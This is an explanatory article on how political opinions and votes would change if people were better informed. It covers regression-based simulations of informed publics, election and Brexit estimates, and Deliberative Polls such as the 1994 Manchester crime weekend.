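# How political and moral views change when people learn more

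## What does it mean to ask what people would think if they knew more?

Most people know little about politics, yet they vote, answer opinion polls and hold firm views on what governments should do. Since about 1990, political scientists have tried to estimate how those views would differ if the same people knew more. These better-informed opinions are counterfactual, so researchers have to infer them from people who already know more or from people they have taught something. An *information effect* is the gap between the opinion a person or public holds and the one it would hold if better informed.

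Writers differ greatly in how much more knowledge they imagine people having. In *Political Knowledge*, the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) warns that "fully informed" is a technical term in this research. It usually means a perfect score on a quiz about political institutions, parties and issues, not omniscience. In his own analysis of a British survey, four correct true-or-false answers were enough to count as fully informed.

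### Informed preferences and interests

Democratic theory gives the people's will a central place but offers little guidance on how to recognise it. Opinion polls now fill that gap. The political scientist Sidney Verba praised them because they give every citizen an equal chance to take part and an equal voice when they do. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, doubts that an equal chance to answer is enough. Political knowledge is scarce, and some social groups have much more of it than others, so a poll may misrepresent what people want even when the sampling is perfect. A government that followed the polls could then enact policies that the public would reject after learning more about them.

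This worry assumes that a person's preferences can differ from her interests, and writers on politics have long disagreed about what interests are. Althaus sets out the main positions in *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of the same book. Marx and Burke held that a group's interests are objective and that an observer can identify them regardless of what its members say. Rousseau held that interests are inseparable from people's expressed wishes. More recent theorists, including Robert Dahl and Walter Lippmann, looked for a middle position. Althaus quotes Jane Mansbridge's version, which in 1983 defined interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". She included in that information the hindsight people would gain from living through the results of every option before choosing one.

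Under Mansbridge's definition, people remain the judges of their own interests, and only their knowledge changes. But the definition demands far more than a quiz does, because the knowledge includes experience of each alternative. Nobody has lived through both the war and the peace, or through two rival health systems in the same decade. Studies of people who pass a knowledge test can therefore only begin to show the preferences Mansbridge had in mind.

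Moral philosophers reached a similar idea by asking what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but would not benefit from it, because the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though she would love it. Cases like these led philosophers to "full information" accounts, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and what each option would be like to live with. John Stuart Mill helped to inspire the approach, and Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others, developed or endorsed it. Sobel accepts it because he thinks informed desires respond to an option as it really is, while uninformed desires may respond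 to a mistaken picture of it. Others, notably David Enoch, deny that anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires can justify using informed desires instead of actual ones.

In Railton's refined version, as Zhuang (2025) restates it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if her fully informed and rational self would want her actual, uninformed self to desire it. The two selves can need different things. For example, an expert has no use for a beginner's textbook, but she might well want her uninformed self to read one.

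The political and philosophical questions overlap but are not the same. The philosophical question is about well-being, or what is good for one person, while a view on taxes or prisons is partly a judgement about what is good or fair for everybody. For example, a well-informed voter may knowingly support a tax that leaves her poorer. Informed policy opinions are therefore evidence of people's considered judgements, and only indirectly of their narrow self-interest.

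### The case that ignorance does little harm

A number of political scientists have argued that actual opinion is very nearly the same as informed opinion, in which case the distinction would have little practical importance. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) separate a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, most individuals reach the preferences they would hold if well informed. In the weak form, many individuals do not, but their errors cancel when opinions are added up, so the public as a whole looks much as it would if everyone were well informed.

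The strong form relies on shortcuts. A voter who knows nothing about economic policy can adopt the position of the party she trusts or follow the endorsement of a group she belongs to. She can also consider how life has been under the present government, as the political scientist Morris Fiorina described. Arthur Lupia, who defends this view, proposed that a voter is competent if she reaches the conclusion she would have reached with the best available information, regardless of how she reaches it. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that this standard makes the argument testable, because if shortcuts work, learning more should not change people's choices.

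It is often hard to tell whether a given shortcut works. Bartels (2008), in *The Irrational Electorate*, recalls an example from Samuel Popkin, a defender of shortcuts. In 1976 President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale in Texas without removing the husk, and Popkin argued that Mexican-American voters had good reason to infer that Ford knew little about them. Bartels replies that neither he nor Popkin knows whether Ford was less sensitive to these voters' concerns than his rival, Ronald Reagan. The broader record is mixed. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) cite their own earlier estimate that about 75 per cent of voters in recent American presidential elections voted "correctly", meaning in line with their fully informed preferences. A later analysis of theirs put the figure nearer 70 per cent. Bartels objects that this later analysis took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and judgements of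 the candidates' performance as given, though any of these may itself rest on a mistake. Even on the higher estimate, about a quarter of voters chose the wrong candidate by their own standards, which is more than enough to decide an election unless the errors offset one another.

The argument that errors do offset one another goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved a theorem about juries in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, a majority of 10,001 jurors is right about 98 per cent of the time. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made a related argument about opinion polls in 1992. If each answer consists of a person's real preference plus a random error, the errors nearly cancel out in the average of a large sample, so collective opinion can be stable and sensible even when many individual answers are not.

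When uninformed people guess at random, the majority stays on the same side, but a poll can still get its size badly wrong. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question about a policy. Thirty of them know the subject, and 24 of those are in favour. The other 70 guess, and 35 of them say yes, so the poll shows 59 per cent support. If the 70 had known the subject and divided as the informed people did, it would have shown 80 per cent.

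Uninformed guesses do not cancel out when they lean in one direction. If a misleading advertisement persuades 14 of the 35 uninformed supporters to say no, support falls to 45 per cent and the policy loses. A larger sample does not help, because a shared error is as large in the average of a million answers as in the average of a hundred. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, therefore says that systematic errors compound where random ones would cancel. Real errors are often systematic. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. Caplan adds, however, that a slight bias does not change the result of an either-or choice, such as a referendum or a two-candidate election, if one option is well ahead. For example, a public slightly biased towards war will still choose peace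 when the case for peace is clear.

Uneven knowledge can distort a poll's result even when people's errors don't favour either side. Suppose a poll asks 50 homeowners and 50 tenants about a proposed tax change. If they all understood it, 40 of the homeowners and 10 of the tenants would support it, which is 50 per cent overall. But only the homeowners understand it. The tenants guess, 25 of them say yes, and the poll shows 65 per cent support. The tenants' errors cancel out, but the even split hides the fact that most tenants would not support the change if they understood it. Althaus concludes that something like this happens in real surveys, where collective preferences can reflect the views of some groups more than others. In the studies that Ahlstrom-Vij reviews, political knowledge is higher among people who are white, educated, older and male.

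### Facts, preferences and values

Information affects some parts of an opinion more directly than others. A *factual belief* is a view about how things are, for example that Britain has more prisoners than any other country in Western Europe (true in 1994). Luskin and colleagues add "empirical premises", which are more debatable claims about how the world works, such as that prison hardens criminals. A *policy preference* is a view about what to do, for example that courts should send fewer people to prison. *Basic values* are the things a person cares about for their own sake, or nearly so, such as safety, mercy or fairness, and how much each counts against the others.

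Learning a new fact can change a person's view of a policy without changing her values. In a simplified model, we score the policy by multiplying how much she cares about each possible result by how likely she thinks it is, then adding up the products. She supports the policy if the total is positive. Suppose she gives a fall in crime a weight of 10 and the cost of new prisons, which is certain, a weight of −4. If she thinks more prisons have a 70 per cent chance of reducing crime, the total is 7 − 4 = 3 and she is in favour. Then she learns that prison works less well than she thought and lowers the chance to 30 per cent. The total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and she is against, though she cares about crime and money as much as before. If she had lowered the chance only to 50 per cent, the total would have been 1 and she would still have been in favour despite learning something new, so an unchanged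 preference is poor evidence that someone ignored the facts.

Researchers who bring people together to discuss policy generally have this mechanism in mind. *Deliberative Distortions*, a paper on what can go wrong in such discussions, describes the hope that participants will get a better sense of which policies to favour given their own values and interests. But values may not stay fixed. Luskin and colleagues expected little change in values when they studied a British sample that discussed crime for a weekend, so they asked most of their value questions only once, before the event. Yet they also report that experts at the event asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused. Such an exercise may change how much a person minds the conviction of an innocent man, even if it teaches her no new facts.

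### How to measure a change of opinion

*Net change* is how much a group's average or percentage shifts after opposite individual changes cancel out. *Gross change* is the share of individuals who changed their answer in either direction. If 20 people out of 100 move towards a policy and 15 move away, gross change is 35 per cent and net change is 5 percentage points. If many people changed their answers but net change was zero, that would be evidence against the idea that shortcuts lead individuals to the opinions they would hold if informed, but it would fit the idea that individual errors cancel out in the total.

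The British discussions of crime came close to that pattern. On a five-point scale, average agreement that death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes went from 3.80 to 3.79, almost no net change. Yet 42 per cent of the participants gave a different answer the second time. Most of these moves were short: 21 per cent of participants moved into, out of or across the neutral middle, including 8 per cent who switched sides. Some of this movement would have occurred without any learning. Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people who answer the same question twice, two years apart, change their answers almost as if at random. Gross change therefore overstates the effect of information unless it is compared with the change in a control group of comparable people who answer the same questions without receiving the information or discussion.

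Studies report the size of a change in several units. *Percentage points* measure the difference between two percentages. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that at a 2011 discussion event in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose 35 points, from 43 to 78 per cent. *Scale points* are steps on an answer scale, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An average on such a scale can shift by at most 4 points, but Luskin and colleagues argue that even a 1-point shift would be extraordinary, because many people start near their informed position and some of the moves cancel out. Among the larger changes in their data, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell by about half a point, from 3.68 to 3.19.

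The *standard deviation* measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing shifts by it lets readers compare them across scales of different lengths. The British researchers combined their questions on punishment into an index running from 0 to 1. Its average fell by 0.059, and its standard deviation before the event was 0.157, so the shift was 0.38 standard deviations. That equals about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who started in the middle and moved by this amount would become more lenient than about 65 per cent of the original participants.

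Such a shift can produce a large or small change in percentage points, depending on how many people agreed at the start. On the same bell-curve assumption, a shift of 0.38 standard deviations moves about 15 per cent of people from no to yes if the public starts evenly divided, but only about 3 per cent if 2 per cent agree at the start.

### Three ways to estimate informed opinion

Researchers have used three main methods, and each brings people closer to being informed in a different sense. In a *simulation*, they take an existing survey and estimate statistically what respondents would say if they held the views of well-informed people with the same social characteristics. Nobody learns anything, so the estimate depends on the assumption that knowledge explains why the views of well-informed people differ from those of the rest.

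In studies of *deliberation*, researchers change what actual people know. The best-known form is the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample answers a survey, receives balanced materials, discusses the issue, questions experts and answers the survey again. Stanford University presents the results as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become not only more informed but also more engaged.

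In an *information experiment*, researchers give facts to a randomly chosen part of a sample and compare its views with those of the rest. Because the choice is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the facts. But researchers usually provide only a little information, often a few sentences or a handful of statistics, whereas Mansbridge's definition requires a lifetime of hindsight.

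## How is a fully informed public simulated, and how different does it look?

The quickest way for pollsters to look for informed opinion is to count only the people who know the subject. They can do this by asking questions so hard that many people answer "don't know", and then ignoring those people. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) repeats Althaus's objection that the people who drop out come mostly from particular social groups, so those who remain may be informed but are unlikely to be representative.

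Political knowledge is so uneven that a sample of well-informed Americans would include too many men, white people and rich people to represent the public. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) summarises research that Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter published in 1996. On a 50-question quiz, American adults got about half the answers right. The best-informed 30 per cent averaged more than seven in ten, and the least-informed 30 per cent about one in four. In a 1989 survey, three-quarters of the women scored below the median man. Older white men with family incomes above $50,000 scored over two and a half times as high as younger black women with family incomes below $20,000.

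A simulation keeps everyone in the sample and changes only their knowledge. Two 1996 works established this approach. Bartels applied it to presidential elections in *Uninformed votes*, and Delli Carpini and Keeter compared the policy opinions of more and less informed people within the same social groups. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) then simulated informed opinion on a wide range of policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys. He extended the work in his 2003 book.

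### A small example

Suppose 50 women and 50 men answer a yes-or-no question about a new law. Ten of the women and 30 of the men are well informed.

| | Well informed | Support among them | Less informed | Support among them | Actual support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 30% | 40 | 70% | 62% | 30% |
| Men | 30 | 60% | 20 | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Everyone | 40 | 52.5% | 60 | 70% | 63% | 45% |

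In the actual poll, 63 of the 100 people support the law. To simulate an informed public, we assume that all 50 women would split in the same proportions as the informed women, and all 50 men in the same proportions as the informed men. Support then falls to 45 per cent (15 women and 30 men), so the law loses its majority. The gap between women and men also grows from 2 points in the actual poll, where it is small because the less informed members of both groups answer alike, to 30 points in the simulation.

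If only the 40 informed people were counted, support would be 52.5 per cent, because three-quarters of them are men. In the simulation, women make up half of the public, as they do in reality.

The estimate of women's views now depends on very few people, since 10 women stand in for 50. If one more of the 10 had supported the law, simulated support would rise to 40 per cent among women and 50 per cent overall. Real surveys have much larger samples but the same problem, because the groups that know least about politics contain the fewest informed people from whom to estimate the views of the rest.

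### Althaus's equation

Real respondents differ in far more than their sex. No survey is large enough to contain a well-informed counterpart for every divorced Catholic union member who rents a home in a small town. Althaus therefore estimates how opinion varies with each characteristic and adds the results together. He uses logit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no answers, and the equation for each policy question has this form:

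ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bK + (c₁D₁ + … + cₙDₙ) + (d₁KD₁ + … + dₙKDₙ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- p is the probability that a person supports the policy, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of support. A probability of 75 per cent, for example, gives odds of 3. Using the logarithm of the odds (ln) keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100 per cent.
- K is the person's score on the knowledge scale.
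- D₁ to Dₙ are social characteristics. Most take the value 1 if the person has the characteristic and 0 if not.
- a is the starting point, for someone with a knowledge score of zero and none of the listed characteristics.
- b is the effect of one more point of knowledge on a person with none of the listed characteristics.
- Each c is the difference that a characteristic makes among people with a knowledge score of zero.
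- Each d belongs to an *interaction*, the product of knowledge and a characteristic. It measures how much more, or less, knowledge matters for people with that characteristic.

The equation fits the small example exactly if K is 1 for informed people, D is 1 for women, and a = 0.85, b = −0.44, c = 0 and d = −1.25. For an informed man, the right-hand side is 0.85 − 0.44 = 0.41, which gives a 60 per cent chance of support. For an informed woman, it is 0.41 − 1.25 = −0.84, or 30 per cent. Without the interaction, the effect of learning in the equation would be the same for women and men, so the equation could not show that learning lowers support much more among women.

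Althaus applies the equation in four steps:

1. He gives every respondent a knowledge score, using the factual questions in the survey.
2. He estimates a, b and all the c's and d's from the answers of people who gave an opinion.
3. He raises everyone's K to the highest score, leaves their social characteristics alone, recalculates the interactions and works out each person's new probability of supporting the policy.
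4. He averages these probabilities over the whole sample. The average is the simulated collective preference, and its distance from the actual survey result is the information effect.

People who answered "don't know" are left out of the second step because they gave no opinion to explain. But the survey still records their knowledge scores and social characteristics, so the third step can estimate a probability for them too. If 80 out of 100 people answer a question, the ordinary poll result describes those 80, while the simulated result describes all 100. Delli Carpini notes that informed people are more likely to hold opinions, so part of an information effect can come from adding people who had answered "don't know".

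The third step produces a probability for each person, which represents the average view of informed people like them rather than a forecast of what that person would think. A woman whose simulated support is 30 per cent might have her own reasons to disagree with most informed people like her. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, Caplan suggests that the error term, the part of people's answers that an equation leaves unexplained, might be better described as their personal preferences. He thinks this matters little in politics, because everyone has to live with the same policy and only the overall distribution of opinion counts.

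### What changes and what stays the same

The knowledge questions resemble those on a civics exam. American respondents might have to say what office a named person holds, which party controls each house of Congress, or whether the federal deficit has grown. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that scales with as few as five such questions perform about as well as longer ones, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Scores on short scales also agree with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are.

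Arthur Lupia, the defender of shortcuts, doubts that these facts matter, and asks what an ordinary citizen gains from knowing the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a correct answer can be good evidence of wider political knowledge without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as a medical sign can be good evidence of a disease. Nobody needs to know that Britain's Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation in order to vote well, but people who follow politics usually do know it. On this reading, raising K to its maximum stands for gaining all the knowledge that normally goes with a perfect score. It may also stand for gaining other traits of people who get perfect scores, in which case the simulated effect of knowledge includes the effects of those traits.

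Another objection is that a civics quiz does not measure knowledge that comes from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry or to suffer racism. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the simulation preserves much of this knowledge by holding income, race and similar characteristics constant. It estimates what a poor person would think if she kept her experience of poverty and also knew how the political system worked. That is plausible for experiences that closely follow social categories, but the simulation does not add experience that a person lacks, so a rich respondent with a perfect score still does not know what hunger is like.

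The list of characteristics that the equation holds constant in effect defines what makes someone the same person after she has learned more. Althaus's list includes education, income, age, race, sex, marital status, occupation, religion, union membership, home ownership, region and party loyalty. Ahlstrom-Vij explains that a very short list fails because an equation that held nothing constant would give everyone the same informed opinion, and we would learn little about any particular person. A very long list also fails, since holding people's existing attitudes constant would rule out most changes of opinion from the start.

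It is not always clear which traits a simulation should hold constant. An inclination towards authoritarianism predicts political views very well and may be partly innate, but Ahlstrom-Vij would not hold it constant, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether it develops. Althaus treats party loyalty as part of who a person is, but someone who learned where the parties stood might change her party. Holding her loyalty constant would then hide part of the effect of learning.

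### Policy opinions in the United States

In simulations using the 1988 and 1992 surveys, Althaus found that polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

His 2003 book describes the direction for each type of issue. According to the passages that Ahlstrom-Vij quotes, fully informed opinion was:

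- less conservative on social issues, the environment and equal rights;
- more conservative on questions of morality and on the proper limits of government;
- more dovish in foreign policy, but also more interventionist, meaning readier to take an active part in the world.

Looking only at questions about the environment, or only at questions about the limits of government, would give the wrong idea of the overall direction. Even on questions about private life, the simulated public was more liberal on social issues but more conservative on morality.

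Across all the questions in the book, collective opinion shifted by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while an individual's probability of support changed by an average of 12.8 points. The two numbers would be equal if everybody had moved in the same direction, so about half the individual movement cancelled out. This partly supports the argument that errors disappear in large groups, but the remaining movement was enough to change the collective preference on nearly half the questions about governance.

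In Althaus's simulations, views changed most among high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas, the groups one would expect to know least. They changed less among college graduates, affluent people and residents of cities and suburbs. This is partly because someone with a near-perfect knowledge score has little left to gain. The difference also means that ordinary polls misstate the informed views of disadvantaged groups more than those of privileged groups.

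The size and direction of the shift vary from one question to another. General political knowledge alone cannot explain this, because a person has the same general knowledge whichever question she answers. In his 2003 book, Althaus attributes some of the variation to subject matter, because most people are familiar with some of the issues in surveys but not others.

Delli Carpini and Keeter's comparisons suggest that the direction may be mixed partly because information leads different groups to different conclusions. Delli Carpini reports that informed women were more supportive of government programmes to protect women's rights than less informed women of similar backgrounds, and that informed poor people were more supportive of programmes that provide jobs and raise living standards. He thinks these opinions fit the groups' material circumstances better. Self-interest does not explain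 everything, though, since in some cases informed white people were more supportive of policies to help minorities than less informed white people.

### Votes for president

Bartels asked how six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, would have gone if every voter had been fully informed. His method was nearly the same as Althaus's. He used probit regression, which is similar to logit, to estimate how likely well-informed voters with given social characteristics were to vote for each candidate, and then assigned those probabilities to everyone else with the same characteristics.

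Bartels reports that an individual voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed probability by about ten percentage points on average. He later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and the toss of a coin. For example, if a typical group of voters would support a candidate 70 per cent of the time when fully informed, their actual support would be about 60 per cent.

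Most of these differences cancelled out when Bartels added up the votes. The average gap between the real result and the simulated one was three points, compared with ten for individuals. But three points would decide a close election, and in 1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992 Bartels found strong evidence that the errors had not cancelled completely. The remaining errors mainly helped whoever was already in office. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

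A five-point advantage is large because each point that one of two candidates loses goes to the other. Without it, an incumbent who won by 54 to 46 would lose by 49 to 51. An information effect also need not favour one political programme. Both parties had incumbents in these years, so a better-informed electorate would have helped Republican challengers in some elections and Democratic challengers in others.

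The effect was weaker in later elections. A simulation of the four presidential elections from 1992 to 2004, which extended Bartels's method, found that few people would have switched candidates and that most of the switches would have cancelled out. More knowledge would mainly have raised turnout, which favoured the Democrats in two of the four elections. Bartels's estimates may therefore reflect the elections of the 1970s and 1980s as much as voters in general.

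### Economics and the "enlightened public"

Caplan used a similar method to ask what the public would believe about the economy if it understood economics. His data came from a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists the same questions. He reports in an essay on the website Econlib that the two groups differed systematically on 33 of the 37 questions, often by a wide margin. For example, the public was far more pessimistic about international trade.

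Economists might hold different beliefs from the public only because their incomes, jobs or politics differ. Caplan controlled for many such differences and still found large gaps. He simulated an "enlightened public" in which ordinary people have an economist's training but keep their other characteristics. This public would worry much less about foreign trade than the actual one does.

Caplan's estimate relies on a narrower idea of knowledge than Althaus's. Althaus used a knowledge scale, with correct answers that anyone can look up, while Caplan used the judgement of economists. If economists share a mistaken belief, his enlightened public will share it too. Many of his questions are also about factual beliefs on how the economy works, so the gaps don't directly measure differences in policy preferences. Someone who learns that trade makes the country richer may still want to protect the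 workers who lose from it.

Caplan reads the whole literature as evidence that informed people are more libertarian. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, he writes that their preferences are generally more socially liberal and more economically conservative than the public's actual opinions, and he openly says this conclusion suits him. His description fits Althaus's results on social issues and the limits of government, but it does not fit well with informed people's more conservative views on morality, their less conservative views on the environment, or informed poor people's stronger support for job programmes.

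### Elections in other countries

André Blais and colleagues have run the same kind of simulation on elections in Canada, Henrik Oscarsson on elections in Sweden, and Yosef Bhatti on elections to the European Parliament. Ahlstrom-Vij reviews these studies, and the effects they found are close in size to those Bartels found.

| Elections | Average shift | What would have been different |
|---|---|---|
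| Six United States presidential elections | 3 points | Incumbents lose support, and Democrats lose a little |
| Six Canadian elections | 2.3 points | The outcome probably changes in one |
| Six Swedish elections | 2.7 points | Right-wing parties gain, and the outcome probably changes in two |
| European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden | 3.5 points | A liberal party gains more than 10 points and a social democratic party loses more than 10 |

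These shifts are about half the size of those in policy opinions. A likely reason is that party loyalty helps people decide how to vote but helps less when an interviewer asks about pension rules.

The Swedish and European results favoured the right or the centre, but better information may also win the left some votes. *The electoral consequences of voter ignorance* covers 27 democracies and estimates that many people would have voted differently if they had known more, often enough to change which parties formed the government. It also found provisional support for the idea that poorer people would be more likely to vote for left-wing parties if they were better informed. If the left loses some middle-class voters and gains some poor ones, the overall effect on its vote will depend on how many of each a country has and how much they already know.

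The largest simulated effect on a national vote is for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six questions about politics. About 26 per cent answered all six correctly, and the simulation used their votes to estimate how everyone else would have voted if equally informed. Support for leaving fell 10.6 points, from the official 51.9 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which would have given remaining a comfortable victory. With party loyalty also held constant, support was 42.2 per cent, so the difficult choice of whether to control for it made little difference here.

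Other choices made more difference. In Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier analysis of the same survey, support for remaining in the EU rose by only 5.1 points, from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent. A small part of the difference between the two analyses comes from their starting points. The earlier one started from the votes respondents reported, and the later one from the official result, in which 48.1 per cent chose to remain. Most of the difference must come from the statistical model. The later model allowed for people who did not vote, treated knowledge as either complete or incomplete, and weighted respondents so that fully informed people and the rest were similar in age, sex, income and education. Ahlstrom-Vij also analysed a separate 2019 survey of 30,842 people, using four knowledge questions, and found a shift of 4.3 points.

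In all these versions, more knowledge would have meant more support for remaining. Applying the shift to the official result gives a majority for remaining in every version, from about 52 per cent on the lowest estimate to close to 59 per cent on the highest. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size. A simulated shift of five points could easily have been three or ten if the researcher had made other reasonable choices.

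Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen conclude from the research as a whole that more informed voters do not consistently favour any party or ideology. Results from individual countries support this conclusion, as informed voters moved towards challengers in the United States, towards the right in Sweden and towards the European Union in Britain.

### Comparing simulations with people who learn

Researchers can test a simulation by giving people information and checking whether their opinions move in the predicted direction. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the regression method with Deliberative Polling on the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent policy areas, contrary to the view that shortcuts make knowledge unnecessary.

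Even a perfect test of this kind would be hard to interpret, because the two methods produce different kinds of informed people. Ahlstrom-Vij cites Althaus's argument that being informed involves ways of thinking and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. A simulation is based on the opinions of people who have had years to acquire both. If its results differed from those of a weekend of discussion, that could mean either that the simulation was wrong or that the weekend was too short.

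Researchers have recently tried to simulate informed opinion with language models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes artificial "citizens" that researchers created by giving six models the survey records of real people on a panel that considered whether to resume construction of a plant. Before the panel received any information, 57 per cent of its members wanted to resume construction, compared with 29 to 89 per cent of the artificial citizens, depending on the model. The simulations were usually right about which of two social groups was more favourable, but their estimates of support within groups were wrong by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

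Support in the real panel rose slightly after its members were informed, to 59.3 per cent, but it fell in five of the six models after they were given summaries of the information. In one model it dropped from 89.0 to 61.4 per cent. A researcher who compared only the final figures might have thought this simulation a success, because it ended much closer to the panel's informed opinion, even though support had moved in the opposite direction from the panel's.

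## What happens when a random sample learns about an issue and discusses it?

In a Deliberative Poll, researchers give a random sample of people a reason to learn about an issue, sources to learn from and a weekend to discuss it, rather than raising their knowledge scores in a simulation. The political scientist James Fishkin set out the method in a 1991 book, and he and his colleague Robert Luskin have since done much of the research on it.

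George Gallup, a pioneer of opinion polling, hoped polls would turn the nation into a town meeting, where citizens hear the arguments and then give their opinions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, object that ordinary polls survey people who mostly haven't heard the arguments.

### The procedure

Organisers interview a random sample of the public before inviting them to the event. Random selection gives every citizen an equal chance of taking part, whereas an open meeting attracts people who already care about the issue. Interviewing people first records their opinions before the invitation gives them a reason to read up on the subject. The interviews also cover people who later decline, so researchers can check whether they differ from those who attend. To attract people with little interest in politics, organisers cover travel and lodging and usually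 pay participants a fee.

Those who accept receive a booklet that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. A board of people with different stakes in the issue typically checks it for accuracy and balance. Fishkin and Luskin count the weeks before the event as part of the process, because participants start to follow the news more closely and discuss the subject with family and friends. But people tend to talk to others like themselves and choose sources they agree with, so this early learning can be one-sided.

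At the event, organisers assign participants at random to small groups, usually of 10 to 20 people, so that each group has a mix of backgrounds and opinions. A trained moderator encourages shy people to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure that the group hears all the main arguments. Nobody asks the group to agree. *Deliberative Distortions* explains that seeking consensus, or even holding a show of hands, could push people towards the majority view.

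Each group also drafts questions for panels of experts and politicians, who answer them in front of all the participants. Most of the questions are about the costs and consequences of policies rather than simple facts. Experts often disagree about the answers, so organisers choose panellists with opposing views.

Finally, participants answer the original questionnaire again. Some organisers also survey a control group over the same period. Television companies often broadcast the proceedings, which lets other citizens follow the arguments and gives participants another reason to prepare.

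A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that happens between the invitation and the last questionnaire, so it cannot show how much of a change came from the booklet, the discussions or the experts.

### Crime in Manchester, 1994

The first Deliberative Poll was about rising crime. Interviewers questioned 869 British voters, 74 per cent of those selected. Of these, 301 came to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994, about a quarter of the original selection. Luskin and colleagues offered them a hotel room, £50, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question politicians. The participants spent five and a half hours in 20 small groups, as well as three hours questioning experts and two questioning members of Parliament from the three main parties.

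Participants closely resembled the people who did not come. The two groups differed significantly on only 14 of 102 measures of background, knowledge and opinion, compared with about five expected by chance, and none of the 14 concerned punishment. The clearest difference was in knowledge. On five of the eight factual questions, participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer, so they had slightly less to learn than the general public.

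The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group, so its data cannot directly rule out that the whole country changed its mind about crime that spring. Luskin and colleagues think this very unlikely, because nothing obvious in the news would explain such a change. They also point to a 1996 American poll with two control groups, in which most of the significant changes held up when compared with either group.

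Participants learned a good deal about crime. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 per cent. But they learned nothing measurable about politics in general, and their average score on all seven usable true-or-false questions rose only from 52.0 to 61.7 per cent, or about two-thirds of a question per person. Someone who guessed every answer would score about 50 per cent.

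The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions, when chance would produce two or three such changes. The table gives ten examples on a five-point scale, where 5 is the strongest support. "Switched sides" counts people who moved from support to opposition or the reverse, but not those who moved to or from neutral.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Changed their answer | Switched sides |
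|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% | 12% |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% | 29% |
| Give all murderers a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 | 47% | 12% |
| Protect the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% | 26% |
| Let courts hear that a suspect stayed silent | 3.39 | 2.96 | 60% | 26% |
| Arm police officers on duty | 2.67 | 2.36 | 51% | 6% |
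| Have firmer discipline in schools | 4.28 | 4.44 | 42% | 2% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% | 18% |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | 51% | 10% |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% | 8% |

Luskin and colleagues found that participants became less punitive. Their answers to 12 of the 16 questions on punishment changed significantly, all in that direction. They also became more protective of defendants' rights on six questions, though on a seventh they agreed more strongly that court rules should be less on the side of the accused. But large majorities still wanted the death penalty, tougher prisons and life sentences to last for life.

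Participants came to put more faith in parents and schools to reduce crime and less in economic remedies, so "more liberal" would be a poor description of the changes as a whole. When they had to choose the three best of six approaches, the score for reducing unemployment and poverty fell from 3.10 to 2.35 on a four-point scale, the largest change on any question in the poll.

The average usually moved but stayed on the same side of neutral. It crossed to the other side on only four questions, including the two in the table about silence. Participants had leaned towards letting courts take a suspect's silence into account, and afterwards they leaned very slightly against it.

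More than half the participants changed their answer about the presumption of innocence, and nearly a fifth switched sides, but the average fell by only 0.02. Many people also changed their answers about the death penalty while the average stayed about the same. Without a control group, researchers cannot tell how much of this was reconsideration and how much was random answering. Net changes are harder to explain by random answering, because random changes would largely cancel out.

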